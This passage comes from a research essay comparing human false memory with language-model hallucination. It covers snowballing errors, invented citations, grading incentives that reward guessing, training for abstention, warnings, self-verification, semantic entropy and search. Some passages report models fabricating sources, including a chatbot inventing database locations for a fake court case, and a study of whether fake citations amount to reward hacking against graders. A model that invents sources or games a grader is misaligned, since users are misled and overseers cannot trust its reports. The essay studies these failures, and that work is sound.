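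The island experiment could test this. Researchers could give each article about the fourteen lantern festivals an identifier and train the model to cite it. If the model then described an Oskel Lantern Festival, its citation would show whether it was using another town's article. A model that could cite the fourteen accurately but gave no citation for Oskel would have a useful form of source monitoring.

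### Errors that build on earlier output

After an invented name appears in a model's reply, the hidden states that follow are the same whether the model wrote the name or a researcher typed it in. A person who imagines a word may later remember the effort of imagining it, but a model has only a partial counterpart to this. The hidden state just before a word contains a prediction of what comes next, so the model could in principle compare the word with what it would have been likely to write.

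In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Muru Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes/no questions, such as whether a US senator had ever represented a certain state and attended a certain college (none had). The models often began with a wrong answer and then made false claims to support it. When the researchers presented those claims in a separate conversation, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The models therefore often had the knowledge to reject a claim they had just made.

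Current models often reason at length before answering. This lets them check a claim before committing to it, but in a long chain of reasoning, an early mistake can also affect more of the text that follows.

Ranjan and colleagues worry that a model which can't recognise its own output will treat its mistakes as facts from the user. That could happen, but snowballing can also occur without the model mistaking who wrote the text. An opening "yes" is usually followed by reasons for "yes", and a model trained to predict text will tend to produce them. Researchers could separate these explanations by placing the same false claim in the user's message in some trials and in the model's earlier reply in others. If the model built on the claim equally in both cases, information about who made it would not be affecting the response.

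### Asking a model for its source

In the 2023 New York case over invented court decisions, one of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT for its source for one of the decisions. The chatbot replied that the decision existed and could be found on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two legal databases. Neither contained it, so the request for a source had produced another, more convincing false claim.

People also guess sources based on what is plausible. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of someone who decides that a statement must have come from a left-wing newspaper because it fits the paper's politics. A model asked to support a claim about eating disorders can likewise put together a likely author, journal and year. Such guesses may be right when many documents attribute the claim to the same source, but they are least reliable for obscure subjects, where GPT-4o invented the most references.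 A chatbot with a search tool can look for a real source instead of relying on its own memory.

The wording of the request probably matters. "What is your source?" presumes that there is one, and GPT-OSS invented far more when asked questions that presumed something existed than when asked whether it existed. "Did you learn this from a particular source, or are you inferring it?" at least includes an option that is correct when there is no source. The model's answer would still be predicted text, so researchers would need to check it against the training data, as they could with OLMo-7B.

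The results from people suggest that asking a model where a claim came from should help more when the model is repeating a false document than when it is inventing something. A model that learned of bixonimania from the fake studies has a real source to report, and could mention that the claim came from a preprint. There is no such document behind the Delta Air train crash. To test this, researchers could train one copy of a model on a few unreliable articles about a made-up disease, then ask that copy and an untrained one about the disease, with and without a question about the source. If models resemble people, the source question should make the trained copy more cautious but do little for the untrained copy, and might even lead the untrained copy to invent a journal.

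## Guessing or holding back: what training rewards

A person who is unsure where a memory came from can still decide whether to report it. The number of false memories people report therefore depends partly on how confident they need to be before answering. They can raise or lower that standard when the stakes change. Training largely sets a model's standard, and some researchers think current training sets it too low.

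### Free and forced reports

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, separate two ways of scoring a memory. Quantity is the share of what happened that a person reports correctly, and accuracy is the share of their statements that are correct. A witness who names three of the five people in a room scores 60% for quantity and 100% for accuracy. If she also names somebody who wasn't there, her accuracy score falls to 75%, but her quantity score stays at 60%.

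In experiments published in 1994, some people had to answer every question, while others could skip questions and gained as much for a right answer as they lost for a wrong one. The second group's accuracy, the share of their answers that were right, was 19 percentage points higher on average, and the share of all questions they answered correctly was only 3 points lower. When a single wrong answer would cost people all their winnings, accuracy rose by another 15 points and a quarter of them made no errors, but the share of all questions answered correctly fell by 13 points.

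Paying people for each correct answer generally doesn't help them recall more. When experimenters urge people to be less inhibited about answering, most of the extra items they report are wrong.

Koriat and Goldsmith explain these results with a simple model. A person finds the best available answer, estimates the probability that it is correct, and reports it if that probability reaches a minimum, called the report criterion. They simulated someone whose answers are spread evenly over eleven levels of confidence, from 0% to 100%, and whose confidence is exactly right on average. The table shows three cases.

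| Minimum confidence | Questions answered | Accuracy | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (forced to answer) | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 55% | 75% | 41% |
| 90% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

Raising the criterion from 0% to 50% loses few correct answers, because most of the withheld answers were wrong, but raising it from 50% to 90% loses many more correct ones. This matches the results with the two levels of incentive.

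The trade-off depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which psychologists call resolution. A person with perfect resolution could withhold every wrong answer without losing any right ones, while a person with no resolution would lose right answers by holding back and be no more accurate on the rest. Resolution is different from calibration, which only requires confidence to match the average rate of success. Someone who is right half the time and gives every answer a 50% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which answers to withhold.

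An incentive can lower confidence without improving resolution. *Reducing cheap talk?* describes an experiment in which Koriat and colleagues paid people for accurately predicting what they would remember. The paid group's predictions were lower overall than those of unpaid people in a separate experiment. The paid group remembered less after a week than after ten minutes, but they still didn't predict this difference.

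Forcing people to guess can also affect what they remember later. *The Impact of Emotion and Sex on Fabrication and False Memory Formation* explains that participants in forced-fabrication experiments make up the false details themselves. Otgaar, Mangiulli and colleagues (2023) review research on fabrication in *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects* and conclude that people can come to remember things they made up, much as they can with things somebody else suggested.

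A chatbot's guess in conversation does not change its weights, so it does not make the same guess more likely in later conversations. But developers also train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers, a grader scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. A lucky guess during this training makes that answer more likely, and probably makes the model more likely to guess in general.

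### Why learning from text produces errors

In September 2025 Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang published an influential two-part explanation, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The first part shows that base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been fine-tuned, will make errors even if their training text contains none.

The proof compares producing statements with judging them. Take a set of plausible statements, of which V are valid and E are errors. Any language model gives each statement a probability, so it can also serve as a judge that accepts a statement whenever its probability is above 1/E. Now test this judge on a mixture that is half real text and half randomly chosen errors. The theorem says that

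rate of errors produced ≥ 2 × (rate of errors in judging) − V/E − δ.

Here δ is the gap between how often the model produces statements that the judge accepts and how often such statements occur in real text. Standard training keeps δ small, because if the gap were large, scaling the probabilities of those statements up or down would lower the loss.

The judge can err by accepting a false statement or rejecting a valid one. If it accepts a false statement, the model produces that statement with probability greater than 1/E. The statement makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, so the mistake adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the judge's. Suppose instead that the judge rejects valid statements that make up 10% of real text, and therefore 5% of the test. If δ is zero, the model must produce rejected statements 10% of the time. Few rejected statements are valid, and the model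 gives each of those a low probability, so almost all of that 10% must be errors.

Suppose a model has no information about a woman's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. One date is valid and the other 364 are errors. Because 1/365 is just below the threshold of 1/364, the judge rejects every date and is wrong on half of the test. The theorem then implies that the model's error rate is at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is almost exactly the true rate of 364/365.

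Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so base models rarely misspell words. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the theory links the error rate to the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

This doesn't mean that a model can't learn a fact from a single mention. The argument uses a method of Alan Turing's for estimating how often something entirely new will turn up. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings were of species she saw only once, the chance that her next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Facts seen once likewise indicate how many questions will concern facts the model has never seen. The bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

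error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of training examples that are one-off facts, N is the number of training examples, and E is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays with s = 20% and δ = 0, a billion examples guarantee an error rate of about 19%, but a million guarantee only 8%.

### From missing facts to new statements

Kalai and Vempala had proved a simpler version in 2024 that didn't cover users' questions or replies such as "I don't know". They showed that a calibrated model must hallucinate at roughly the rate of the "missing mass", the probability that the model hasn't seen a new statement drawn from the source of its training text. They assumed that true statements are rare among plausible ones, and that nothing in the training text makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another.

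Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, kept those two assumptions and found that calibration was not essential. Hallucination depends instead on how often a model produces statements absent from its training text, which they call innovation. In their framework, a model that never innovates can't hallucinate, and one that does innovate will hallucinate with high probability. One of the 2024 bounds weakened as the training text grew, which left open the possibility that enough data would solve the problem. Das and Srivastava's bound rules this out for any model that continues to innovate.

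The second assumption is reasonable for birthdays but much less so for facts that a model can infer, as GPT-3.5 did when it worked out that "City 50337" was Paris. Under the theorem's assumptions, a new statement of that kind would be no more likely to be true than any other. We can therefore learn little from the theorem about how often a model errs when its training text contains useful clues.

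The theory also applies only loosely to invented names such as the "Delta Air train crash". Its bounds assume that users' questions resemble those in the training text, where few people ask about events that never happened. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* lists unusual questions as a separate source of error but gives no error rate for them.

The theory fits better when a model supplies the invented name itself, but facts seen only once still don't clearly explain the error. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, that most real papers appear many times, on home pages, CVs and publication servers. Few references should therefore be facts seen only once, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may simply be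 worse than a database at storing exact titles. That is plausible, but it doesn't predict how many references a model will invent.

The main inequality shows that a model that is bad at recognizing errors must produce them, but a model that is good at recognizing them may still produce them. Most of the models that Spracklen and colleagues tested could usually spot invented software packages, including some the models had invented themselves.

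Not all errors come from missing knowledge. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could choose between two similar scientists after reading a description that fitted both except for one decisive fact. Over 2,925 questions, error rates in the main test ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. Models often chose the wrong scientist even when they correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. The scientists were all real, so these errors were not false recall, but they show that supplying a missing fact isn't always enough to prevent a mistake.

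### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guesses

The theory doesn't imply that hallucination is inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Fine-tuning could bring a model closer to this behavior, and the second part of the explanation covers why it hasn't done so enough.

Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points and "I don't know" earns nothing. If the chance of being right is p, the average value of answering is

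p − L(1 − p),

which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L).

| Points lost for an error | Answer if p is above | Value at p = 30% | Value at p = 60% | Value at p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.80 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.00 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing someone's birthday earns a higher expected score than admitting ignorance, even though the chance of being right is only one in 365. Examiners have long known this. *No Special K!* (2007) describes an experiment with questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, in which some participants lost a quarter of a point for each error. With that penalty, a blind guess on a question with five options is worth 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0 points on average.

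Most tests of language models have no such penalty. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular ones gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, used a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful but honest reply could score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

They also ran two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, and then told the models to make their best guess.

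| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

o4-mini beats GPT-5-mini on the ordinary test if only right answers count. If each error lost a point, GPT-5-mini would score about −5 per hundred questions and o4-mini about −56. The two models seem to know similar amounts, since they score almost the same when both have to guess, but GPT-5-mini has a much stricter criterion for answering.

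This again compares free and forced reports, and it shows that GPT-5-mini's caution was selective. When it could decline to answer, 43% of the answers it gave were right. When it had to guess, it answered about 62 more questions out of every hundred and got about 6 more right, or 9% of the extra answers. By holding back, it missed about a quarter of the right answers it could have given but avoided nearly three-quarters of the wrong ones.

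Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can adjust its criterion. They tested this on four larger models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but not enough. With a penalty of three or nine points, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by answering nothing. People in the 1994 experiments responded much more effectively to high stakes.

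A developer who counts only right answers may also reject a useful remedy. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. Their scores imply that this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14% and its right answers from 49% to 42%, so the safer version would look worse on an ordinary leaderboard.

A test that includes invented things can discourage guessing even if it doesn't penalize wrong answers. Suppose a model estimates a 50% chance that a festival exists and a 20% chance of naming the right city if it does. Naming a city would be right 10% of the time, while replying that there is no such festival would be right 50% of the time. But if every festival on the test is real, that reply always scores zero. Tests made up entirely of real things may therefore teach models to accept whatever a question presumes.

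### Whether later training causes invention

The grading argument shows that developers have a reason to favour models that guess, but it doesn't prove that this is why models guess. In its announcement of the original paper, also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, OpenAI acknowledges that tests do not directly cause hallucinations. Tests contribute only if developers use the scores to choose models and training methods.

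Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for the effect by following open-weight models through successive stages of training. The study used 900 questions about law, science and medicine. A third of them had correct works to cite that were easy to find, a third had works that were real but obscure, and the rest had no correct work to cite. To check the last group, Naboulsi searched four databases for works with similar titles.

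The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after later training. Asking for citations greatly increased fabrication in the fine-tuned models but reduced it in three of the four base models. Asking for citations also had a larger effect than asking for an equally long answer without mentioning them.

Naboulsi then trained a simple scoring program on surface features of citations, with no information about which works existed. It scored the fine-tuned models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. A human grader who doesn't check references might also reward answers for having more citations.

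But Naboulsi had predicted that later training would increase fabrication most on the questions where it was most tempting, and it didn't. Fine-tuned models may be better at following an instruction to cite something. Base models often continue a text instead of answering it, so their low fabrication rate may partly reflect how few references they give. The results are good evidence that fine-tuned models fabricate more, but they don't show whether fine-tuning made the models worse at telling real works from invented ones or just more likely to produce references. To find out whether rewards are responsible, somebody would have to change the rewards during training.

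### Teaching models to refuse

The most direct remedy is to train a model on examples of refusal. Researchers have tried this for some years. For example, R-Tuning, a method from 2024, trains models to answer "I don't know". The examples work well only if they match the questions that the particular model can't answer, because another model may answer the same questions easily.

Cheang and colleagues trained a version of Llama to refuse questions about unfamiliar people. It refused 82% of the questions where refusal was useful and 29.5% of those where it was needless. Treating these as hit and false-alarm rates gives a d′ of about 1.5, so the model was not just refusing at random. Because it had learned to refuse questions about the unfamiliar, it would probably also refuse many questions about obscure real things.

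Fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know may teach it to guess. When Gekhman and colleagues did this, errors fell at first and then rose as the model learned the new answers. One possible reason is that each example shows the model giving a confident answer that its weights don't contain. The model would then learn to answer even when it has nothing to recall, as well as learning the new fact. Developers could stop the training early or leave out unknown facts, but neither helps a model recognise an invented name.

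Training to refuse can also fail when a name contains suggestive parts, as the surnames did in the experiment by Wang and colleagues.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for abstaining without anyone deciding in advance which questions it should refuse. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes adding a reward for "I don't know" to training that otherwise rewards correct answers. Moderate rewards substantially reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. The size of the reward controlled the trade-off between wrong answers and performance. Changing a model's criterion, meaning how confident it must be before it answers, would produce the same kind of trade-off, so the result alone doesn't show that the models became better at recognising what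 they didn't know.

Setting the reward for abstaining too high can make a model abstain on everything, and the model may then be unable to recover. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model tries the same question several times, and training strengthens the attempts that score above their average. If every attempt is "I don't know", all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from comparing them. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) proposes a law for when such training collapses and a way to repair it.

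Developers can instead have a model state its confidence and reward it for stating it accurately. A standard measure is the Brier score, (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. If a model has a 30% chance of being right and says so, its average score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. But if it gives a nonsense answer with 0% confidence, it scores 0, the best possible score. The reward therefore also needs to favor right answers. If developers give one point for each right answer and subtract the Brier score, the honest attempt gets 0.30 − 0.21 = 0.09 on average, while the nonsense answer still gets 0.

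*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares many such rewards. The table gives some of the results, with average confidence calculated from the accuracy and calibration figures. The last column shows how often a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one; chance would give 0.5.

| Reward used in training | Right answers | Average confidence | Right ranked above wrong |
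|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9% | 60% | 0.77 |
| Right answers only | 17% | 98% | 0.44 |
| Brier score only | 0% | 5% | – |
| Log-1 | 18% | 33% | 0.73 |
| Brier-2 | 7% | 14% | 0.96 |

As one would expect, training on the Brier score alone produced a model that was never right and had almost no confidence. Log-1, one of the better variants, doubled the share of right answers and improved calibration by making the model far less overconfident. But its resolution, meaning how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, was no better than the original model's.

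Brier-2 seems to have done the reverse, with an excellent ranking score but fewer right answers than before training. That score may be misleading, because if the model learned to give poor answers to difficult questions with almost no confidence, its errors would be very easy to rank.

None of these results comes from a test on invented names. A better-calibrated model might still give the same low confidence to an invented festival and a small real one, since neither left much trace in its weights. The remedy would then reduce false recall only by stopping the model from answering questions about either.

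### Whether reasoning makes models less willing to abstain

Developers usually train reasoning models with reinforcement learning on problems that have checkable answers, such as math problems. If only a correct final answer earns a reward, a model gains nothing by answering "I don't know". Such training might therefore make models less willing to abstain, and most of the reasoning models in PhantomBench invented more than other models when a question presumed that something existed.

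The row for "right answers only" in the table above shows how this could happen. After that training, the model's average confidence was 98%, although it was right only 17% of the time. It had also become slightly more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. So the reward both lowered the criterion and removed the difference in confidence that the model would have needed to decide when to abstain.

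But the reward may be at fault, not reasoning itself. GPT-5-mini is a reasoning model, as is o4-mini, yet it left 63% of the SimpleQA questions unanswered. In PhantomBench, GPT-OSS also invented fewer dates when it reasoned more. OpenAI adds in its announcement that knowing one's limits can take less ability than answering correctly. A small model that knows no Māori can easily decline a question in that language, while one that knows a little has to work out whether it knows enough.

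A clearer test would be to train two copies of one model on the same reasoning problems, penalising wrong answers in only one. Researchers could then ask both copies about invented festivals and obscure real ones. If the penalty increased refusals equally for both kinds, it would only have made the model more cautious. If it increased refusals mainly for the invented festivals, it would have taught the model to use whatever difference it can detect between real and invented ones.

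## Warnings, checking and outside records at the time of answering

Only developers can change what training rewards, but anyone can add a warning to a question, ask a chatbot to check its answer or give it a document to read. Psychologists have tried similar remedies on people during or close to a memory test. Some help people tell true memories from false ones, while others only make them more cautious.

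### Warnings about the missing word

In 1997 Gallo, Roberts and Seamon explained the word-list illusion to some people before the lists began. These people falsely recognised fewer lures than either people who got no warning or people who were only urged to avoid mistakes. Bixter and Daniel (2013), in *Working memory differences in illusory recollection of critical lures*, add that the warning made people less likely to say they "remembered" a lure. In later experiments, an early warning generally weakened the illusion but did not remove it.

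In 2002, two psychologists at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested whether the warning has to come before the lists. In one experiment, groups of 18 young adults heard eight lists of ten words, at four seconds per word. The last column of the table gives d′ between studied words and lures, calculated from the group averages.

| | Studied words called old | Lures called old | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
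| No warning | 86% | 86% | 0 |
| Warning after the lists, before the test | 80% | 61% | 0.6 |
| Warning before the lists | 84% | 40% | 1.2 |

The early warning cut false recognition by more than half and barely reduced correct answers, so it did more than make people cautious. Everyone who got it tried to work out the missing word while listening, although nobody had suggested this. Someone who thinks "the missing word is *sleep*" during the list can later remember that thought and reject the word.

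People who get a late warning can no longer do this, so they can only make better use of what they have already stored. When the words came every two seconds, the late warning still reduced young adults' acceptance of lures from 90% to 70%, but it also made them worse at telling studied words from unrelated ones. It had no significant effect among adults aged 60 to 80.

Looking for the missing word while memorising the others is hard. *Effective Warnings in the Deese-Roediger-McDermott False-Memory Paradigm* found that warnings substantially reduced false memories when the missing word was easy to identify. In *The corrective effects of warning on false memories in the DRM paradigm*, dividing young adults' attention during the lists increased false recall, and a warning did not prevent the increase. Bixter and Daniel measured how well students could remember words while doing arithmetic.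 Among 39 students who were warned, those who did well on this task accepted fewer lures (a correlation of −0.49), but the researchers found no such link among unwarned students.

Practice can make a warning more effective. Watson, McDermott and Balota (2004), in *Attempting to avoid false memories in the Deese/Roediger-McDermott paradigm*, had people study and recall the same 60 words five times. Warned young adults had almost stopped recalling lures by the second round. Older adults improved on the first round but made no further progress.

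The wording of a late warning also matters. In 2011 Miller and colleagues devised a "criterion warning", which tells people to reject any word that merely seems to fit the theme of a list. It reduced false recognition from 77% to 46%. Their paper, *The Strategic Nature of False Recognition in the DRM Paradigm*, proposes that people normally apply a lax standard to words that seem to fit a theme and a strict one to other words.

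In *Investigating a bias account of emotional false memories using a criterion warning*, Cooper, Shah and colleagues (2024) compared this warning with a standard one, giving both after the lists. For emotionally neutral lists, people accepted 61% of lures with no warning, 54% with the standard warning and 41% with the criterion warning. Their acceptance of studied words fell only from 62% to 56%. Studied words fit the theme too, so if people had only become stricter about words on the theme, both rates should have fallen by similar amounts. They probably also relied more on their memory of the actual words.

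Late warnings work well on eyewitnesses who have read false details about an event. *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect* (Blank and Launay, 2014) combined the results of 25 papers. A warning just before the test reduced the effect of the false details to less than half its usual size, with almost no harm to people's memory for other details. Warnings that also explained why the experimenters had planted false information seemed especially effective. As with questions about sources, it helps that the witnesses had actually read the false detail somewhere.

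### Telling a model that something may not exist

A warning in a prompt is most like a warning given after the lists, because the model has already finished training. In *Multi-model assurance analysis*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) gave six language models 300 short medical cases, each containing one made-up test, sign or disease. On average, the models accepted or elaborated on the made-up detail in 66% of replies. A prompt that told them to use only clinically validated information and to acknowledge uncertainty reduced this to 44%. For GPT-4o, the best of the six, the rate fell from 53% to 23%.

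Every case contained a made-up detail, so the experiment doesn't show whether the prompt helped the models identify inventions or only made them more doubtful of everything. *FreshLLMs* (Vu and colleagues, 2023) gives some reason to suspect the latter. Telling models to check a question's premise improved their answers when the premise was false, but could make them worse when it was true.

A general request for honesty may do little. Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he did not write, despite an instruction to answer "I don't know" if unsure. *HACK* (2025) studies errors about facts that a model knows, and some of the prompts it uses to bring out those errors contain truthfulness instructions, such as "Do not speculate or include information you're unsure about." Gallo and his colleagues likewise found that urging people to avoid mistakes helped less than explaining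 the particular mistake.

Blank and Launay classify warnings by how specific they are. From least to most specific, researchers can tell participants that an account may contain errors, that it does, or which detail is false. Researchers could adapt this for models by mixing invented festivals with obscure real ones and varying the prompt. They could tell the model in one prompt that a festival may not exist, and in another that half the festivals in the test are invented. If d′ stayed the same while abstention rose, the warnings would only be shifting the criterion.

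Training text can serve as an early warning. Articles explaining that phones have no seahorse emoji identify the error in advance, as the young adults did when they worked out the missing word. Such articles can protect a model only against inventions that somebody has already noticed and written about.

### Time to check

People need time to correct a false memory. In *Strategic Processes In False Recognition Memory*, Heit, Brockdorff and Lamberts (2004) had students judge each test word when a tone sounded, 200, 400, 600 or 1,100 milliseconds after the word appeared. At the shortest delay, students could already distinguish studied words from unrelated ones, but they accepted related lures about as often as studied words. With more time, they tended to accept more studied words and fewer lures. Heit and colleagues conclude that false recognition comes mainly from a fast, automatic process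 and that a slower, deliberate one partly corrects it.

Warning the students before the lists made them less willing to call any word old, but no better at telling studied words from lures. Even for lists whose missing word was easy to identify, d′ was 0.28 with a warning and 0.33 without. The researchers had mixed words from eight lists in random order, which probably made the missing words harder to work out. The students may also have had too little time to use the warning. In Endo's *Effects of Prior Warning and Response Deadline on False Memory*, a warning reduced false recognition when people had eight seconds to answer, but not when they had four.

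A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so writing more tokens before answering gives it more computation for checking the answer. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, invented fewer dates when it reasoned more. The resemblance to the students may go beyond the outcome, because in both cases later processing can bring up information that conflicts with the first response. But a model may also use the extra tokens to add details to an invention instead of checking it.

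### Checking a draft with separate questions

One way to make sure the extra processing includes a check is to have the model question its own draft. Dhuliawala and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. The model writes a draft, then questions that test the draft's claims. It answers those questions without seeing the draft, then revises the draft to fit the answers.

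On questions that asked for lists, such as politicians born in a given city, Llama 65B gave an average of 2.95 wrong names and 0.59 right ones before verification, and 0.68 wrong and 0.38 right afterward. If verification only removed names, it removed 77% of the wrong ones and 36% of the right ones. Treating a kept name as an "old" response in a recognition test gives a d′ of about 1.1, so the model was distinguishing right names from wrong ones, not just shortening its lists. However, most of the wrong names belonged to real people, and the model is no longer recent.

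The separate questions work partly because they are easier to answer. Llama could often give the correct birthplace of a politician it had wrongly included in a list. Jung and Gonen's results suggest that asking whether an entity exists would help with invented names. GPT-OSS 20B gave locations for most of the invented entities but classified only 5% as existing. A program that requested a location only after the model had answered "yes" to the existence question would therefore let through at most about 5% of the invented entities. It might also reject many obscure real entities, so a fair test would have to include those.

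Checking a draft in a new conversation has no close human equivalent. A person who has written "sleep" on one test can't set that memory aside on the next, whereas a model in a new conversation has no access to its draft. Careful checking can reduce errors in both people and models, but the model's advantage comes from checking without its earlier answer.

### Asking the same question several times

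Repeating an answer is weak evidence that a human memory is true. Koriat, Pansky and Goldsmith (2011) note that false recall of the lure tends to stay high or even rise over time. According to *Manipulations of List Type in the DRM Paradigm*, the illusion also recurs reliably when researchers test the same people again. Agreement between people is also weak evidence, because those who heard the same list often make the same mistake.

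Asking the same question repeatedly reveals more about a language model than about a person, because a new conversation contains no trace of the model's earlier answers. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, suggests asking a model the same question in several ways and training it to say "I don't know" when it doesn't reliably answer correctly. This training requires someone to know the right answers. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, the paper that reserves "confabulation" for arbitrary errors, uses only the amount of disagreement among the model's answers.

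The method samples several answers to a question and groups those with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. "It happened in Ohio" and "The crash was in Ohio" would form one group, even though the words differ. If p(C) is the probability that an answer belongs to group C, the semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ p(C) ln p(C).

In the simplest version, p(C) is just the share of sampled answers in the group. Suppose a model answers ten times that the Delta Air train crash happened somewhere: four times in Ohio, three in Colorado, two in Texas and once in Maine. The semantic entropy is

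−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 1.28.

If all ten answers are Ohio, the entropy is 0, even if the wording varies. The method compares meanings because an entropy based on exact wording would be ln 10, or 2.30, in both cases if all ten sentences were different.

Across several small and medium-sized models and sets of questions, semantic entropy was higher for a random wrong answer than for a random correct one about 79% of the time, compared with about 69% for entropy based on wording. A user can apply the simplest version of semantic entropy without access to a model's weights, although sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as sampling one.

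Low entropy across repeated answers can make an invention look like secure knowledge, because strong associations can lead a model to give the same false answer every time. If a model has no information about where someone was born and chooses evenly among 200 cities, the entropy is ln 200, or 5.3. If the surname makes one city 95% likely and leaves 5% for a single alternative, the entropy is only 0.2, even if the person doesn't exist.

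When Spracklen and colleagues studied software package names invented by language models, the same name came back every time in 43% of cases, so the entropy across those answers would be zero. Similarly, when Kalai and colleagues made GPT-5 abstain whenever two answers disagreed, about a third of its wrong answers remained. Sampling catches arbitrary inventions well but tends to miss those most like the critical lure.

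The main similarity here is that strong associations can make both people and models repeat an error. But a person's second answer may also depend on remembering the first, while separately sampled answers from a model agree only because the same weights and question tend to produce them.

### Changing the token probabilities

Developers can also change how a model chooses tokens. The most familiar setting is temperature, T. The model chooses a token with score zᵢ with probability proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), so lowering T makes high-scoring tokens more likely but leaves their order unchanged. If an invented name already has the highest score, a low temperature will only make the model repeat it more consistently. In the experiment by Omar and colleagues, setting the temperature to zero did not significantly reduce how often the models accepted made-up medical details.

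Other methods change the ranking of candidate tokens. *DoLa* (Chuang and colleagues, 2023) compares predictions from a model's earlier and later layers and favours tokens that become more probable in the later ones. It improved small Llama models' scores on a test of common misconceptions. That test covers false claims about real things, so the result isn't good evidence that the method reduces false recall of invented ones.

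### Looking it up

The most dependable remedy for a doubtful memory is to consult a record instead. Someone who has kept the word list can check whether "sleep" is on it. A search tool does something similar for a model by finding pages and copying their text into the context window. Both remedies work by replacing recall with reading. This is probably why GPT-4.1, which had the list in its context window, accepted far fewer lures than the Rice students.

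Search also helps models answer questions about real facts. OpenAI reported in March 2025 that a version of GPT-4o with web search answered 90% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with about 38% for GPT-4o without it. Those questions have short, settled answers that are usually on the web, so the gain may be smaller on harder questions.

Finding a document doesn't guarantee that a model will use it correctly. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested commercial legal research tools that search databases of real cases and statutes. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. The tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without such a database. When a question wrongly presumed that Justice Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell*, one tool accepted the premise and added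 further false details.

Models can also invent the records they cite. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar (2025), in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, gave eight AI search tools extracts from news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address of each. The tools gave incorrect answers to more than 60% of 1,600 queries. Of 200 citations from Grok 3, one of the tools, 154 led to error pages. These results are from early 2025, and current tools may do better. The results still show why a program should check that a cited page exists and contains the claim, and not just ask the model for a link.

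An empty search is stronger evidence that something never existed when the web covers the subject thoroughly. Suppose half the names in a test are real, and a search never finds a page about an invented one. If it finds pages for 95% of the real names, a name with no page has about a 5% chance of being real (0.05/1.05). If the real names are so obscure that it finds only 60% of them, the chance is 29% (0.40/1.40). After an empty search, it may therefore be reasonable for a model to answer that a train crash never happened, but for a small film festival it would be safer to say that the search found no record of it.

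A search that returns a false page can be worse than one that returns nothing. A model that has never encountered bixonimania might decline to describe it until a search returns the fake studies, and then repeat their misinformation. Warnings about a source should help here, as they helped misled eyewitnesses, because the misinformation comes from a particular document.

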